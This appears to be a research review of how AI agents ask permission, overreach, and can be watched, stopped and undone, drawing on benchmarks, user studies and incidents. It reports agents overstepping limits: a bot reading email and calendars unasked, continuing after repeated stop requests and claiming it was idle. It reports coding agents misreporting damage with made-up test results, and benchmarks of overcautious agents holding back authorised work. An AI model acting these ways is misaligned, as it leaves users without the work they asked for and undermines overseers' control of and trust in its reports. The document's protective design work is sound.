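Explicit rules helped far more than anything else Pochampally tried. One policy let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Given policies like this and all the relevant facts, three models scored between 97.3% and 100%. Their few errors under the plainly worded rules were unnecessary questions. This fits the earlier finding that agents overreach less when users state limits in their requests. But a real user is more likely to write "check with me about anything important", which leaves the model to decide what is important.

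Agents also need to ask questions that the user can answer. When an agent had asked a simple permission question, replying "Yes, go ahead with that action" led it to act in 117 of 120 cases. After a question about timing, the same reply worked only a third of the time. If an agent asks "Shall I send this now or wait until Monday?", it can't tell from "yes" which option the user wants.

Other tests have found that some agents ask too much. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark of workplace decisions, found that models held back authorised work far more often than they allowed unsafe work, according to Pochampally's summary. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Mistral Large 3 carried out only 8% of clear instructions in one test, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 23%.

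Asking for facts and asking for permission may be separate habits, so an agent could well ask its user for unnecessary details and still act without permission. *LHAW* (2026), which removes information from long tasks, found that GPT-5.2 often asked unnecessary questions. In DelegationBench, the later GPT-5.6 models acted too readily. The comparison is only suggestive because the two benchmarks tested different versions.

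### When to ask during a long task

A question can also come at the wrong time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed one piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and supplied it at a chosen point in the work. In some tasks the missing piece was the goal, such as what the agent should produce. In others it was an input, such as which data to use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the benchmark where timing mattered most:

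| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learns the goal late has already built the wrong thing. Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs remain worth asking about until roughly halfway through a task, but most of the benefit had gone by 30% here too. They also write that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than none. Their code-repair results contradict this, since telling the agent about a missing constraint 90% of the way through gave a success rate of 68%, compared with 56% for never telling it. Some of these figures rest on a handful of tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the early drop.

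The team then let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-asker, which is debatable because every task had something missing. But its questions about goals came too late to help much.

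Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage in checking early. Their scheduled checkpoints cut total time by about 29% when the agent's mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also quicker than a single review at the end, because users had fewer steps to look through.

People were poor judges of which tasks needed checking. They wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed easy, such as filling a shopping cart, although agents often failed at them. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by basing their schedule on measured error rates. They also suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

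An agent usually needs to ask about the goal first and for permission later. If a user says "tell Dana", the agent should find out at the start whether that means an email or a text message, but the user can't approve the wording until the agent has written it.

### How often Claude Code stops itself

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that, in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic reports that Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns on these tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

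Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

At most of these stops, the agent asked about how to do the work or what it needed to continue. It stopped to get approval only about one time in nine, though the product also had its own permission prompts for approval at the time.

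Anthropic takes Claude's higher rate of asking on complex tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, which the rate doesn't measure. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 turns contain a decision that belongs to the user, and two agents each ask in 164 turns. One could catch all 100 decisions, while the other, asking at random, would catch about 16. To tell them apart, somebody would have to examine the turns in which the agent didn't ask.

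Complex turns also tend to involve more actions, which gives the agent more occasions to ask. If a complex turn has ten times as many actions as a simple one, an agent that asks twice as often per turn asks only a fifth as often per action. The figures predate auto mode, which discourages asking, so the current rate may be lower.

### "Clean up my inbox"

There is no agreed answer on whether an agent should ask before cleaning up an inbox. In DelegationBench's two inbox clean-up scenarios, most of the students would have let the agent act both times, but the models acted in 96% of trials on one and only 36% on the other.

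Horvitz's thresholds suggest a way to divide up the work:

| Treatment | Actions | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Do without asking | Sort messages by sender and date, add labels, archive newsletters the user never opens | The request clearly covers them, and mistakes are cheap to fix |
| Collect for one approval | Move old promotions to the Trash, unsubscribe from mailing lists, create filters for future mail | Each is minor, but together they could hide or lose something important |
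| Never do unasked | Delete permanently, reply to or forward a message, share the mailbox | Mistakes are permanent or affect other people |

The agent should first ask whether "clean up" means archiving or deleting. It can then prepare the batch and show it to the user before acting. For 412 promotional messages from 23 senders, the user might take two minutes to check a list of senders with a few sample subject lines. Reading all 412 subject lines at five seconds each would take about 34 minutes, and most people would give up and click "allow".

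Before an agent moves a batch of promotional emails to the Trash, it should take out any receipts from the same shops and list them separately. The user's approval should cover only the listed messages, not emails that arrive later. If the agent also wants to create a filter, it should list that as a separate item, because the filter will affect future mail.

### Asking only before irreversible actions

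A simpler policy would be to ask only before irreversible actions. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an experimental agent that does nearly this. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval, scrolling never does, and a second model decides the uncertain cases, such as clicking a button. The policy produces few questions and lets developers settle many cases in advance, but it fails in several situations.

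**Reading private data.** *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions by whether an agent can undo them, and puts those that leave the outside world unchanged in a separate class. It treats what the agent has learned as always reversible, because the software can cut that text from the agent's context. But cutting the text doesn't help if the agent has already used it in a message or saved it elsewhere. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) explains that tools, memory and communication with other agents each add places where private data can end up. An inbox agent looking for a newsletter doesn't need to open a letter from the user's doctor.

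Reading can also close off choices. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests agents in 60 small simulated worlds, some of which contain records that the agent should leave unread because reading them would rule out later choices. Similarly, if a hiring agent opens a candidate's medical file, the employer can no longer say that it decided without the file, even if the agent ignored its contents.

A user can restore one wrongly archived thread in about five seconds, but restoring 3,000 one by one takes more than four hours. No single change is large enough to make the agent ask, so it has to keep a running total and ask when undoing all its changes would take a lot of effort.

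*Can You Undo It?* (2026) divides actions into five classes of reversibility, but says these classes can't replace judgements about severity or permission, because an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. If an agent cancels a hospital appointment by mistake, the user may be able to book another, but perhaps not for three months.

Users can undo an agent's action only if they know about it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* found that agents acted more readily when an action was reversible. In one condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. An agent that acts without asking because the action is reversible should at least tell the user what it did.

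In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent would ask before sending the report, but its question would leave out the earlier steps that made sending it wrong. Even with the clearest of the four prompts, volunteers approved seven of 30 unsafe requests when the violation depended on a chain of steps.

The policy can also make an agent ask too often. Sending an email is irreversible, but a user who has dictated the exact words and named the recipient has little left to approve. An agent could send a dictated email at once, and show the user any email it wrote itself before sending it.

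## Which permission designs stop more unwanted actions?

A well-timed permission request offers no protection if the user approves every request. How people respond depends partly on the design of the permission system, and most of the evidence on this comes from programmers. Ting Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared three designs in an experiment with people who don't work in software.

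### A simulated day with 18 actions

In August 2026 Yan recruited US residents through a paid testing service and analysed results from 113 of them. Each person supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day, with email and the calendar in the morning, an airport trip in the afternoon and leftover tasks in the evening. The user's goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. All three designs gave the same plain-language description of each action.

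One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. A second group of 44 had automated review, in which a Claude model let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user. The remaining 35 people first set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

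| | Approve every action | Automated review | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the user saw a prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action rejected about 60% of the overreaching actions but only 6% of the actions they needed. The rules cut prompts by 40% compared with approving each action, but they did not reliably save time because setting them also took time.

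Unlike Claude Code's automated review, the model in this experiment could not block actions. It passed all seven overreach actions to the user, who approved nearly half of them. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport.

### Why the standing rules did worst

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules (81%) to "ask", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so most of the overreach came back to users as prompts:

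| Rule | Overreach actions | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had personally approved 90% of the overreach that went ahead. If they had approved only 40.3% of what they were shown, as the people who decided on everything did, the rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than either of the other designs.

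Part of the difference in approval rates is a selection effect. Someone who chose "never" for private information saw no prompts about it, so the people who did see them were more permissive. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even when automatic outcomes are counted, 60.4% of overreach went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve each action.

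Yan's data don't show why people with rules approved so many requests. They may have assumed that any request reaching them had already passed a filter, but the experiment did not test this. Some people also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want an assistant to do in similar situations. In 56 cases, someone had answered "never" about a similar action but later set an "ask" rule that covered the action. They approved it in 24 of those cases when prompted.

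"Ask" was a sensible choice for three of the categories, because a "never" rule for spending, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport. For private information, "never" would have blocked only overreach, and 23 of the 35 people still chose "ask". If everyone had chosen "never" for that category, the rules would have blocked 54% of overreach, about the same as automated review. But participants didn't know what the assistant was going to request, so they couldn't tell that "never" would block only overreach.

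Some of the actions Yan counts as overreach may have been welcome. For example, the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked it to. All 31 people who got a prompt about the call under an "ask" rule approved it, as did 88% of those who had to review every action. When the call is excluded, people who reviewed every action blocked 68% of overreach.

The experiment detected no difference in how much control people felt they had under the three designs. A company that surveyed its users about control would therefore be unlikely to learn which design protected them best.

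The experiment has several limits. It is the work of one author, and participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation with no real money or mail at stake. Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random but later put all new recruits in the rules group, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. Among the original recruits, the rules did even worse, blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, but only 16 of those recruits used rules.

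The evidence that rules did worse than automated review is weaker. The adjusted gap was 14.5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The 20.1-point gap between rules and approving every action remained significant.

A real product might also enforce the rules less reliably. Yan sorted the simulated actions into categories by hand, but a product would need software to do this. In a separate test, an AI classifier failed to recognise 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

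### Why people caught more here than in Anthropic's test

People asked to approve each action in Yan's experiment refused 59.6% of overreach, while Anthropic's paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two other sources help explain the gap. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers judged requests from an agent. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a post on a developer's blog, analyses about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure.

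| | How common bad requests were | What people saw | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | A command | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest prompt | 50% | A short description | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | 39% | A plain-language description | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev's game | About 34% | A command | 66.3% |

The short session in Yan's experiment can't explain most of the gap, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early on. Plain language probably helped more. Most people can judge "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", but a command such as "python3 setup.py" doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 reports it analysed.

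But players of the game also saw raw commands, and they caught about two-thirds of the threats. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands but did much worse when a familiar name hid the danger. For example, "npm run analyze" ran a script that sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script, but 64.7% of players approved the command.

The gap most likely arose because the groups differed in how often they saw bad requests and whether they expected them. Players knew that the point of the game was to catch threats, and Yan told participants to make decisions as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers thought they were in a coding study, and each saw a single dangerous command. Yan's participants also had an easier judgement to make, since turning down a lounge pass they didn't want took no technical knowledge.

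None of these studies varied only the frequency of bad requests, so this explanation is unproven. The players also chose to play a game about security, and many probably came from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Being alert made them suspicious of harmless commands too, and they blocked 45% of requests to clear out old build files. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

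In ordinary use, bad requests are much rarer than one in three, so users of a product that requires approval for every action will probably do worse than Yan's participants, even if the prompts are in plain language.

### Showing the consequence instead of the step

A plain-language prompt can still mislead the user if it describes only the next step. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, the prompt "Send report.csv to the auditor" would be accurate and clear, but the user would not learn that the agent had put raw invoices in the file.

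The team designed an approval screen that supplies this missing history. It quotes the user's original restriction, to send summary totals only, at the top and shows the file's history and the exact tool, attachment and recipient below. These details come from a record of the agent's actions, so the agent can't misdescribe them. Just above the buttons, a sentence states that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that approval would send it to the auditor. The user can open the record entries that support this sentence. The screen doesn't show whether the action breaks the restriction, so the user still has to judge that.

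Volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this prompt, the lowest rate among the four the team tested. After adjustment, the rate was an estimated 7.9 points lower than with a log of the same facts in time order, but the uncertainty ranges from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.

The software can write such a sentence only if it can trace where the file's contents came from. It therefore counts everything the agent used to make a new file as a source of that file, and checks those sources against the user's restriction. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 harmless cases. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it caught 69 when it had a memory of those steps and only 16 when it didn't.

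The team also let the software block actions without asking anyone. Across two small models, attacks that led to a violation fell from 110 to 13 out of 240, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 214 to 206. Blocking prevented about 88% of the violations, whereas volunteers with the best screen refused 76% of unsafe requests. The two tests used different cases, but the results suggest that it is wasteful to ask users about violations the software can already recognise.

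Hossain and colleagues suggest that when the record is incomplete, the software should ask the user and state what is missing. Otherwise it has to guess or block the action. When they removed part of the record and blocked every uncertain action, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

The method also depends on the user stating a restriction. When the software could not compare actions with a stated restriction, it caught only 30 of the 80 multi-step violations and raised three times as many false alarms. Automated reviewers of coding agents also approved far more out-of-scope actions when the request did not state its limits.

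Software can find out the consequences of a single command by running it first. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) run the command in an isolated environment, use a model to judge what changed, and restore the earlier state if the model rejects the changes.

### Between constant prompts and a hidden reviewer

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June. It found that users of the commercial agents often had to choose between frequent prompts and a reviewing model that they could barely see or control.

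Permission settings sometimes failed or didn't exist. Michael and Roesner set Claude's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", but it created a draft without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. ChatGPT's agent mode, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, had no permission settings for its remote browser. It could open Gmail there without the user's permission, which ChatGPT needed in an ordinary chat.

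The research proposals pursue three main goals. Twelve try to reduce the work of setting permissions, 11 express the rules in a mathematically precise form, and 12 enforce them without relying on an AI model's judgement. None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Most of the commercial agents allowed this, but withdrawal could be incomplete. If a user reopened an old Claude Cowork session, the agent still had its earlier folder access, and Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke it within the app.

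Their review compares how the systems work, not how much overreach each one prevents. The designs that fall between the two extremes can still be compared by what they ask of the user and what they are likely to miss:

| Design | What the user has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Read one plan before work starts | The agent meets something the plan didn't foresee |
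| Limits on spending or recipients | Choose an amount or a list of names | An unwanted action falls within the limit |
| Expiring permissions | Renew access when it is needed again | The agent misuses access before it expires |
| Purchase mandates | Sign a purchase, or conditions for one | The wrong purchase meets the conditions |

### Approving a plan

Plan approval replaces many small questions with a single question about the direction of the work. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* gives the coding agent Devin as an example. People seem more willing to object to a plan, since Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests.

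However, an agent writes its plan before it has all the relevant facts. In the airport example, the plan might say "move the meeting to Friday", and the agent might learn only later that the user has a client lunch at that time. The user's approval of the plan doesn't settle whether the agent may cancel the lunch. To protect the user, the software has to compare each later action with the plan and ask again when the two differ. If the software treats approval of the plan as approval of anything that helps to complete it, the agent can go beyond what the user agreed to without asking again.

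### Limits on spending and recipients

Yan suggests that narrower rules, based on details such as the amount or the recipient, might make people more willing to decide in advance. The actions in the simulated day show that the choice of detail matters a lot.

A limit on the price of each purchase could not have blocked the unwanted travel insurance ($12) and lounge pass ($25) without also blocking the ride ($35). A total budget of $40 would have worked for only some participants, because Yan showed the actions in two different orders. If the ride came first, the budget would have covered it and blocked the other two purchases. If the insurance came first, only $28 would have been left, which was too little for the ride.

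A rule that let the agent pay only the car company would have worked in both orders. A rule that let it contact only the dinner host, the roommate and one colleague would have allowed every message the user needed and blocked the call to the airport and the public post about the trip. To write these rules, though, a user would have to think of the right names before the day began.

Yan suggests that if a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that person and ask the user to confirm it. Confirmation matters because repeated approval may reflect hurry or fatigue. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes another approach, in which people state limits in their own words and the system enforces them while the agent works. Such limits are easier to write, but the software still has to interpret them correctly.

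Limits also need to apply to an agent's combined actions. An agent that can spend up to $50 at a time could spend $500 in ten purchases. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes testing for this weakness with a series of small tasks, where the system has to refuse the eleventh because it would exceed the overall limit.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 81.3% of software practitioners said they would be more likely to grant access if its scope were clearly bounded, and 98.1% said the same about read-only access. These answers are evidence of what practitioners would accept, but they don't show how much overreach such limits would prevent.

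### Permissions that expire

An expiring permission limits how long an agent can misuse its access. If the traveller who let an agent search the inbox for a flight number had granted access only for that task, the agent could not have read medical letters there months later. This requires little of the user, because access ends unless they renew it.

The right duration for a permission is hard to choose. If permissions lasted a day, someone who uses five tools every working day would have to answer about 1,300 renewal requests a year, and would probably approve most of them by habit. Year-long permissions would reduce that to five requests, but the agent would keep its access long after most tasks had finished.

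*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. When somebody assigns a task, software reads it and works out which permissions the agent needs. An agent can't misuse a password it never receives, however capable it is. But it is hard to tell from a short request what access the agent needs. "Sort out my trip" could justify access to the calendar, the inbox and a credit card, or to only one of them.

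Permissions can also overlap. *AC4A* (2026) describes a system in which a user can type a request such as "grant access to calendar for July". Removing one permission doesn't necessarily end the access, because another may cover the same information, and the user is responsible for noticing this. If a traveller withdrew access to the July calendar, an agent could still read it if it had permission for the whole year.

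### Purchase mandates

Purchase mandates combine several of these ideas. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy. Google introduced mandates in its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy something. If the user is present, they see the finished order and approve it. The seller has already signed the order, and the user's approval, called a mandate, contains a digital fingerprint of it, so nobody can reuse the approval for a different order. If the user is away, they sign a set of conditions in advance. The agent later chooses a purchase and signs for it with its own key. The seller and the payment companies then use ordinary code, not an AI model, to check whether the purchase meets the conditions.

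AP2 recommends that advance approvals expire as soon as the task allows. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Mandate* that an agent can reuse an approval only if the user's conditions permit repeat purchases and the total stays within budget. This restriction on reuse addresses the problem of small purchases that add up.

A mandate is stronger than an instruction in a chat because the agent can't lose it when the software condenses a long conversation, as OpenClaw lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait. The seller and the payment companies check the mandate themselves, so they can reject a purchase over the limit even if the agent has lost the user's instruction. But mandates work only with sellers that have adopted the system. Aviv and colleagues could not find a complete public version of AP2 to test and built their own, so there is little evidence about how well mandates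 protect real shoppers.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) also points out that a mandate is strong evidence of what somebody signed, but not that the order matched the user's original request. Aviv and colleagues found that an attacker could exploit this gap by misleading the agent before anyone signs. *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) notes that neither AP2 nor a similar system from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe specifies what information a person needs before approving a purchase. A user could therefore sign a mandate as carelessly as they click "allow".

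A careful user can still leave out a condition that matters. Suppose the traveller signs a mandate for a Thursday ride to the airport for no more than $50. If the agent books a car for seven o'clock when the traveller needed it at six, the purchase meets every condition and the payment goes through. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, so a mandate could require a pickup by six, but the traveller would have to think to include the time, and the car company's software would have to be able to check it.

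## How can users see, stop and undo what was done for them?

No permission system blocks every unwanted action, and users can only notice, stop or reverse the ones that get through. Even noticing them was hard with Grok Bot, an office assistant from Elon Musk's company SpaceXSI. Over five days, bots on two employees' laptops made 31 requests for data in their calendar, email, Slack and GitHub accounts, according to *Le bot Grok a mené des actions non autorisées* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a machine-written French summary of an Ars Technica article. Neither employee had asked for this, and some requests came while a laptop was shut or its owner was asleep. One employee told the bot four times to stop acting on its own initiative. The bot agreed to stop suggesting recurring checks, but more requests followed. When asked about them, it checked twice and replied that it had been idle that night.

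Ido Hoorvitch, a researcher at the security firm NewCore, traced the requests to the product's design. Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) explains that Grok Bot regularly activates, checks what is going on and decides whether to act, using the accounts its user has connected. These check-ins left no record in the chat, and users could not turn them off by asking. The bot did ask permission before it changed anything in a connected app, so the complaint is about unrequested reading.

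NewCore sells a gateway that sits between agents and the accounts they use, so it benefits when people worry about this. The employee may also have turned down an offer of regular checks rather than ordered the bot to leave the accounts alone, and the bot's reply fits that reading at least as well. But neither point explains why the bot said it had been idle.

Hoorvitch reported the behaviour to Grok Bot's support team on 4 November. Eight days later a switch for "proactive messages", on by default, appeared in the team administrators' dashboard. SpaceXSI did not respond to requests for comment, so it is unclear whether the report prompted the change. Two days before the report, the company had launched a new version with *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (2026), which promoted bots that "take on work without being asked".

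### Notice of background activity

When an agent starts work without being asked, it should notify the user and state what triggered the work and which accounts it opened. Grok Bot showed new users a short message saying that it would keep working while they were away and interact with connected apps. The message soon scrolled off the screen and did not explain that the bot would open those apps without a request. The documentation mentioned the bot's check-ins but not that it opened connected apps during them.

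Even a clear message at set-up is easy to forget by the time it matters. A notice at the time of each action is harder to miss, but too many would cause the same fatigue as permission prompts. Here, two people's bots made 31 requests over five days, or about three per person per day, so fatigue wasn't a risk. A single daily message could have listed each day's requests.

SpaceXSI's *Settings and notifications* describes notifications for when a bot finishes its work and when it is waiting for the user. A check-in that reads the inbox and finds nothing to report might trigger neither, leaving the user unaware that the bot had read their mail. The guide, updated the day after the new switch appeared, lists no equivalent switch for the individual members whose mail the bots read.

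### Live view

A live view should show what the agent is doing and let the user take over. Grok Bot works on a cloud computer, and users can open a preview to watch it click and type. According to SpaceXSI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026), its designers tried putting the bot's screen beside the conversation, among other layouts, and found that the more visible they made it, the more the product "encouraged users to supervise it". So they reduced it to an icon that turns purple when the computer is active, with a side panel that users can open.

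They made a similar choice about text. When the app displayed a short description of the bot's current step, people wanted to see the other steps too. User research suggested that people mainly wanted to know that the bot hadn't stalled or gone astray. The finished app uses a moving avatar to signal this, and users can hover over it to see the current action.

The animation can reassure users that the bot is working, but not that it is doing the right thing, since a bot deleting the wrong folder looks just as busy as one deleting the right one. The designers' choice is still defensible, because people are poor at watching for rare errors and a constant display would distract them from their own work. But a company that treats supervision as a burden and tries to remove it needs other ways to catch mistakes, and a hidden check-in removes one of them.

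A live view also shows only part of what an agent does. When Grok Bot reads a mailbox through a connected app, the request goes through a separate service instead of the browser, so it probably never appears on the bot's screen. The bot can also keep working overnight, when nobody is watching. *Work with Grok Bot*, a guide from Cursor, whose accounts and cloud computers Grok Bot uses, warns that closing the app does not stop the work.

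### Action logs

An action log should record every tool call, including those that only read data, with the time, the account used, what allowed the call and how it ended. The software that carries out the calls should write the log, because the agent's own report is only text generated from whatever information the model has. If the check-ins left nothing in the chat history, the model may have had no record of them when the employee asked, and "idle" would have been a natural answer. This is a guess, since SpaceXSI has not explained the reply, but it could have been a mistake rather than an attempt to hide the check-ins.

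Users can't rely on an agent to tell them what went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files. Where a report included the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and acknowledged the harm in 21%. In the other 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People are more likely to report an incident when the agent's answer was outrageous, so these percentages don't apply to everyday work.

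Grok Bot's Action Recording log records every tool call, how the call ended and whether the user or an automated check allowed it, according to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. The log could probably have shown whether the bot was idle that night. But it is available only to Enterprise customers, is off by default, and requires them to have their own system to receive the records. Other users have only the chat transcript, which didn't include the check-ins.

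The log also leaves out most of the content, so it would show that a bot had sent a message but not what the message said. This protects privacy, because a log with the full text of every email would be a second copy of the mailbox for someone to steal. But a user who wants to know what the agent told Dana has to look in the sent folder.

How much a log can reveal depends on how the agent works. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mouse click means little on its own, whereas a command or a request to another program is easier to record and inspect, but can do more damage than a single click. When a bot operates a program on screen, Grok Bot's log records the number of actions and the length of the session, but not the clicks or the typed text. If the bot booked the airport car that way, the log might show 40 actions in three minutes but no mention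 of seven o'clock.

A log of commands, like a prompt that shows only a command, leaves out the command's effects. If a routine build command runs a malicious component that secretly reads the user's SSH key, which gives access to other machines, only a log of effects would show that the key was read.

### End-of-task summaries

Few people will read a log after every task, so most will depend on a summary. Cursor advises Grok Bot's users to ask for a report that separates completed actions from those awaiting approval and distinguishes facts the bot found from its assumptions. The advice is good, but the bot writes the report, so the list of completed actions may be wrong.

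The software could fill in that list from the log and leave the agent to explain its choices. After the airport trip, the list might read: "Car booked for 7:00. Email sent to Dana. Meeting moved to Friday at 9:00." A traveller who reads this on Wednesday evening can still change the car to 6:00. "Your trip is all set" would be shorter and more pleasant, but the traveller wouldn't learn the car's booked time until Thursday morning.

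A summary should also mention what the agent read and what it tried but failed to do. A list of changes would not show, for example, that the agent opened the user's bank statements while looking for a booking reference.

### Pause and stop

A stop control has to work even when the agent is misbehaving. SpaceXSI's *Message and collaborate* instructs users to send "Stop now" as a direct message, which takes priority over background work. The guide doesn't make clear whether the software halts the bot automatically or the model has to interpret the message and stop. If stopping depends on the model, a model that has misread its earlier instructions may misread this one too. A button that makes the software block all further tool calls doesn't depend on how the model responds.

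The control also has to work from any device. Cloud agents keep running when the user's laptop is closed, and the user may have only a phone at hand, as Summer Yue did when OpenClaw was deleting her email.

Stopping the model doesn't stop actions that are already waiting to run. Suppose an agent queues 600 emails for deletion at two a second. If the user stops the model after ten seconds, 20 emails are gone, and the other 580 will still be deleted unless the software also clears the queue. The same goes for scheduled jobs, messages set to go out later, and work the agent has passed to another agent.

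Grok Bot users can have several bots that pass work to each other, and SpaceXSI says there is no switch to prevent this. Users have to tell the bots not to message one another and ask each to remember. If a bot keeps starting new work, users have to open its chat and ask it to stop. Like Yue's instruction to wait, these requests are only text that the model may lose or not follow.

Other controls that appear to stop a bot may not fully do so. Hiding a bot from the sidebar doesn't pause its routines, which are jobs that run on a schedule or after a certain event. Deleting a bot ends its routines, but its files and logins can stay on the cloud computer, where the user's other bots can reach them. If the user denies an action, the bot can't try it again until the user's next message.

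The most dependable way to stop an agent is often to withdraw its access in the settings of the service it connects to, such as a mail service, rather than in the agent's own software. The service should then refuse further requests whatever the agent tries. SpaceXSI recommends this for access that a user no longer needs. It is slow in an emergency, though, because someone with five connected services has to find five settings pages.

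A pause is better when the user is unsure, because the agent keeps its place in the task. Grok Bot's routines have a pause button, and if the user has been away for a long time, the app may ask whether to keep them running and pause them if nobody answers. This is a sensible default for jobs the user may have forgotten.

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm if it leaves a task half finished. If the traveller stops the agent after it has moved the meeting but before it has written to Dana, she may be the only one who doesn't know about the change. After a stop, the software should list which steps the agent completed, which it left unfinished and which it never began.

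### Microsoft's principles

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, sets stronger principles than most products now meet. It puts human control ahead of the model's autonomy and of completing the task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model would have to allow people to shut it down, and to abandon a task it could finish only by getting around the rules. Microsoft had not yet trained any model on the draft, and it plans to use a revised version to guide its work from 2027.

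In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared advanced models to powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he wants an authorised person to be able to halt a model at any point in a task.

These statements describe how models and companies ought to behave, and neither is a feature that a user can switch on. Under the draft code, a model trained to accept shutdown still has to receive the order. Nadella's principle comes closer to a software requirement, since a company can cancel an employee's pass without the employee's agreement, but it doesn't specify who counts as authorised. In Grok Bot's case, the person who can switch off the check-ins is the team's administrator, who may not be the person whose calendar the bot is reading.

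### Undoing changes to files

Undo is most practical for files, because software can keep the old version, but users often discover too late that no old version was kept. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the April 2026 study that found so many wrong accounts, collected 290 reports about 13 coding agents. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks and 83 were weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage. Many reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168, the software around it in 218 and the user's review of requests in 105.

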